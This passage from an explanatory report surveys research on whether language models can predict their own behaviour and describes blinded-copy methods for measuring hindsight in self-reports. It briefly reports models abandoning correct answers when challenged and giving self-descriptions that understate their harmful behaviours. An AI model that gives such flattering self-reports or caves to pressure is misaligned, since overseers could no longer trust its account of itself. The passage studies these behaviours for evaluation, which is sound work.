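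Without training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common response. After training on examples of its own answers, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it (49.4% against 36.6%), so a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

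Llama had no such advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer under pressure from a user. It predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Models also failed to predict features of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection to this work. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. A model's advantage in predicting itself may therefore come from this similarity, without the model examining its own processing. An evaluator who wants a baseline need not settle this, because only the accuracy of the prediction matters. Llama's predictions were right less than half the time (48.5%).

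Later results point both ways:

- Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models predicted their own outputs better than other models did, even without special training. In one test, GPT-5.2 predicted without reasoning how it would decide ethical dilemmas after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from Qwen 3 models were slightly more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations from other models, scoring 34.2% against 31.2%.
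- *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two models to predict which questions they would get right. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's successes better than Llama did.
- *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Song and colleagues, in which models' judgements about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, offer a partial explanation for the disagreement. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether it would answer correctly. Across all questions, classifiers using the model's own activations did no better than those using another model's, since models tend to get the same questions right. The model's own activations were more useful on factual questions where the models differed, but gave no advantage in mathematics.

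The largest of these tests is among the least favourable to self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often twelve models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when challenged, and compared those rates with the models' own predictions. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

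The models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.24 with their own behaviour, which looks like a little self-knowledge if the baseline is zero, but two other baselines scored higher. The same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28 with each model's own behaviour, and the average of what the other models said about themselves had a correlation of 0.35. The models seem to have been describing AI assistants in general, and asking about themselves mainly made the description more flattering. For harmful behaviours, their estimates from descriptions were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about them. Frontier models were not detectably better at predicting themselves.

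These results do not necessarily contradict those of Binder and colleagues, who asked about a single answer to a single prompt. A model may be able to compute something about its next answer without having any summary of how it behaves across hundreds of prompts. Training may not give it a reliable summary either. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record also changed its behaviour, so its new predictions partly described how it had behaved before training.

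### When the reconstruction is what we want to measure

A reconstruction can be a poor baseline and still be useful evidence about the model. Suppose the outcome is in the prompt, and let r be the confidence the model says it would have had without it. A blinded copy gives the actual figure, f(w, x). The distance

|r − f(w, x)|

measures how well the model knows what it would have said. In the ten-task example, if blinded copies also gave 0.6 each time, the mean distance would be 0.24. The errors also follow the outcomes, at +0.2 on successes and −0.3 on failures, which suggests hindsight. Errors of the same size with no link to the outcomes would suggest that the model was simply bad at predicting itself.

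We can read the distances that Christian and Mazor measured between "if you didn't know" answers and blinded ones this way. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with yes-or-no answers. A model sees a conversation in which it answered a question that came with a hint, and has to predict whether its answer would change if the hint were removed. The researchers check the prediction by running the prompt without the hint. Training models to predict the effects of many other changes to prompts made them substantially better at this test.

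Models can also underestimate how much a piece of information affects them. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked models that read both images and text what they would answer if one of the two were missing, then removed it. For two models questioned with four alternative wordings, the answers changed more often than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons and less often in four. The wording also affected the predictions. On one dataset, removing a reminder that the answer might stay the same raised the median predicted rate of change from 10.3% to 32.0%.

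An evaluator who uses this distance to measure self-knowledge still has to allow for ordinary variation between runs and for the wording of the instruction. A second model should also try to predict the blinded answer from the same information. If it comes just as close, the first model has shown no special knowledge of itself. The evaluator can also tell one copy that the task succeeded and another that it failed, as Fischhoff did with different groups of students. If the copies then differ in how confident they say they were earlier, the stated outcome caused the difference.
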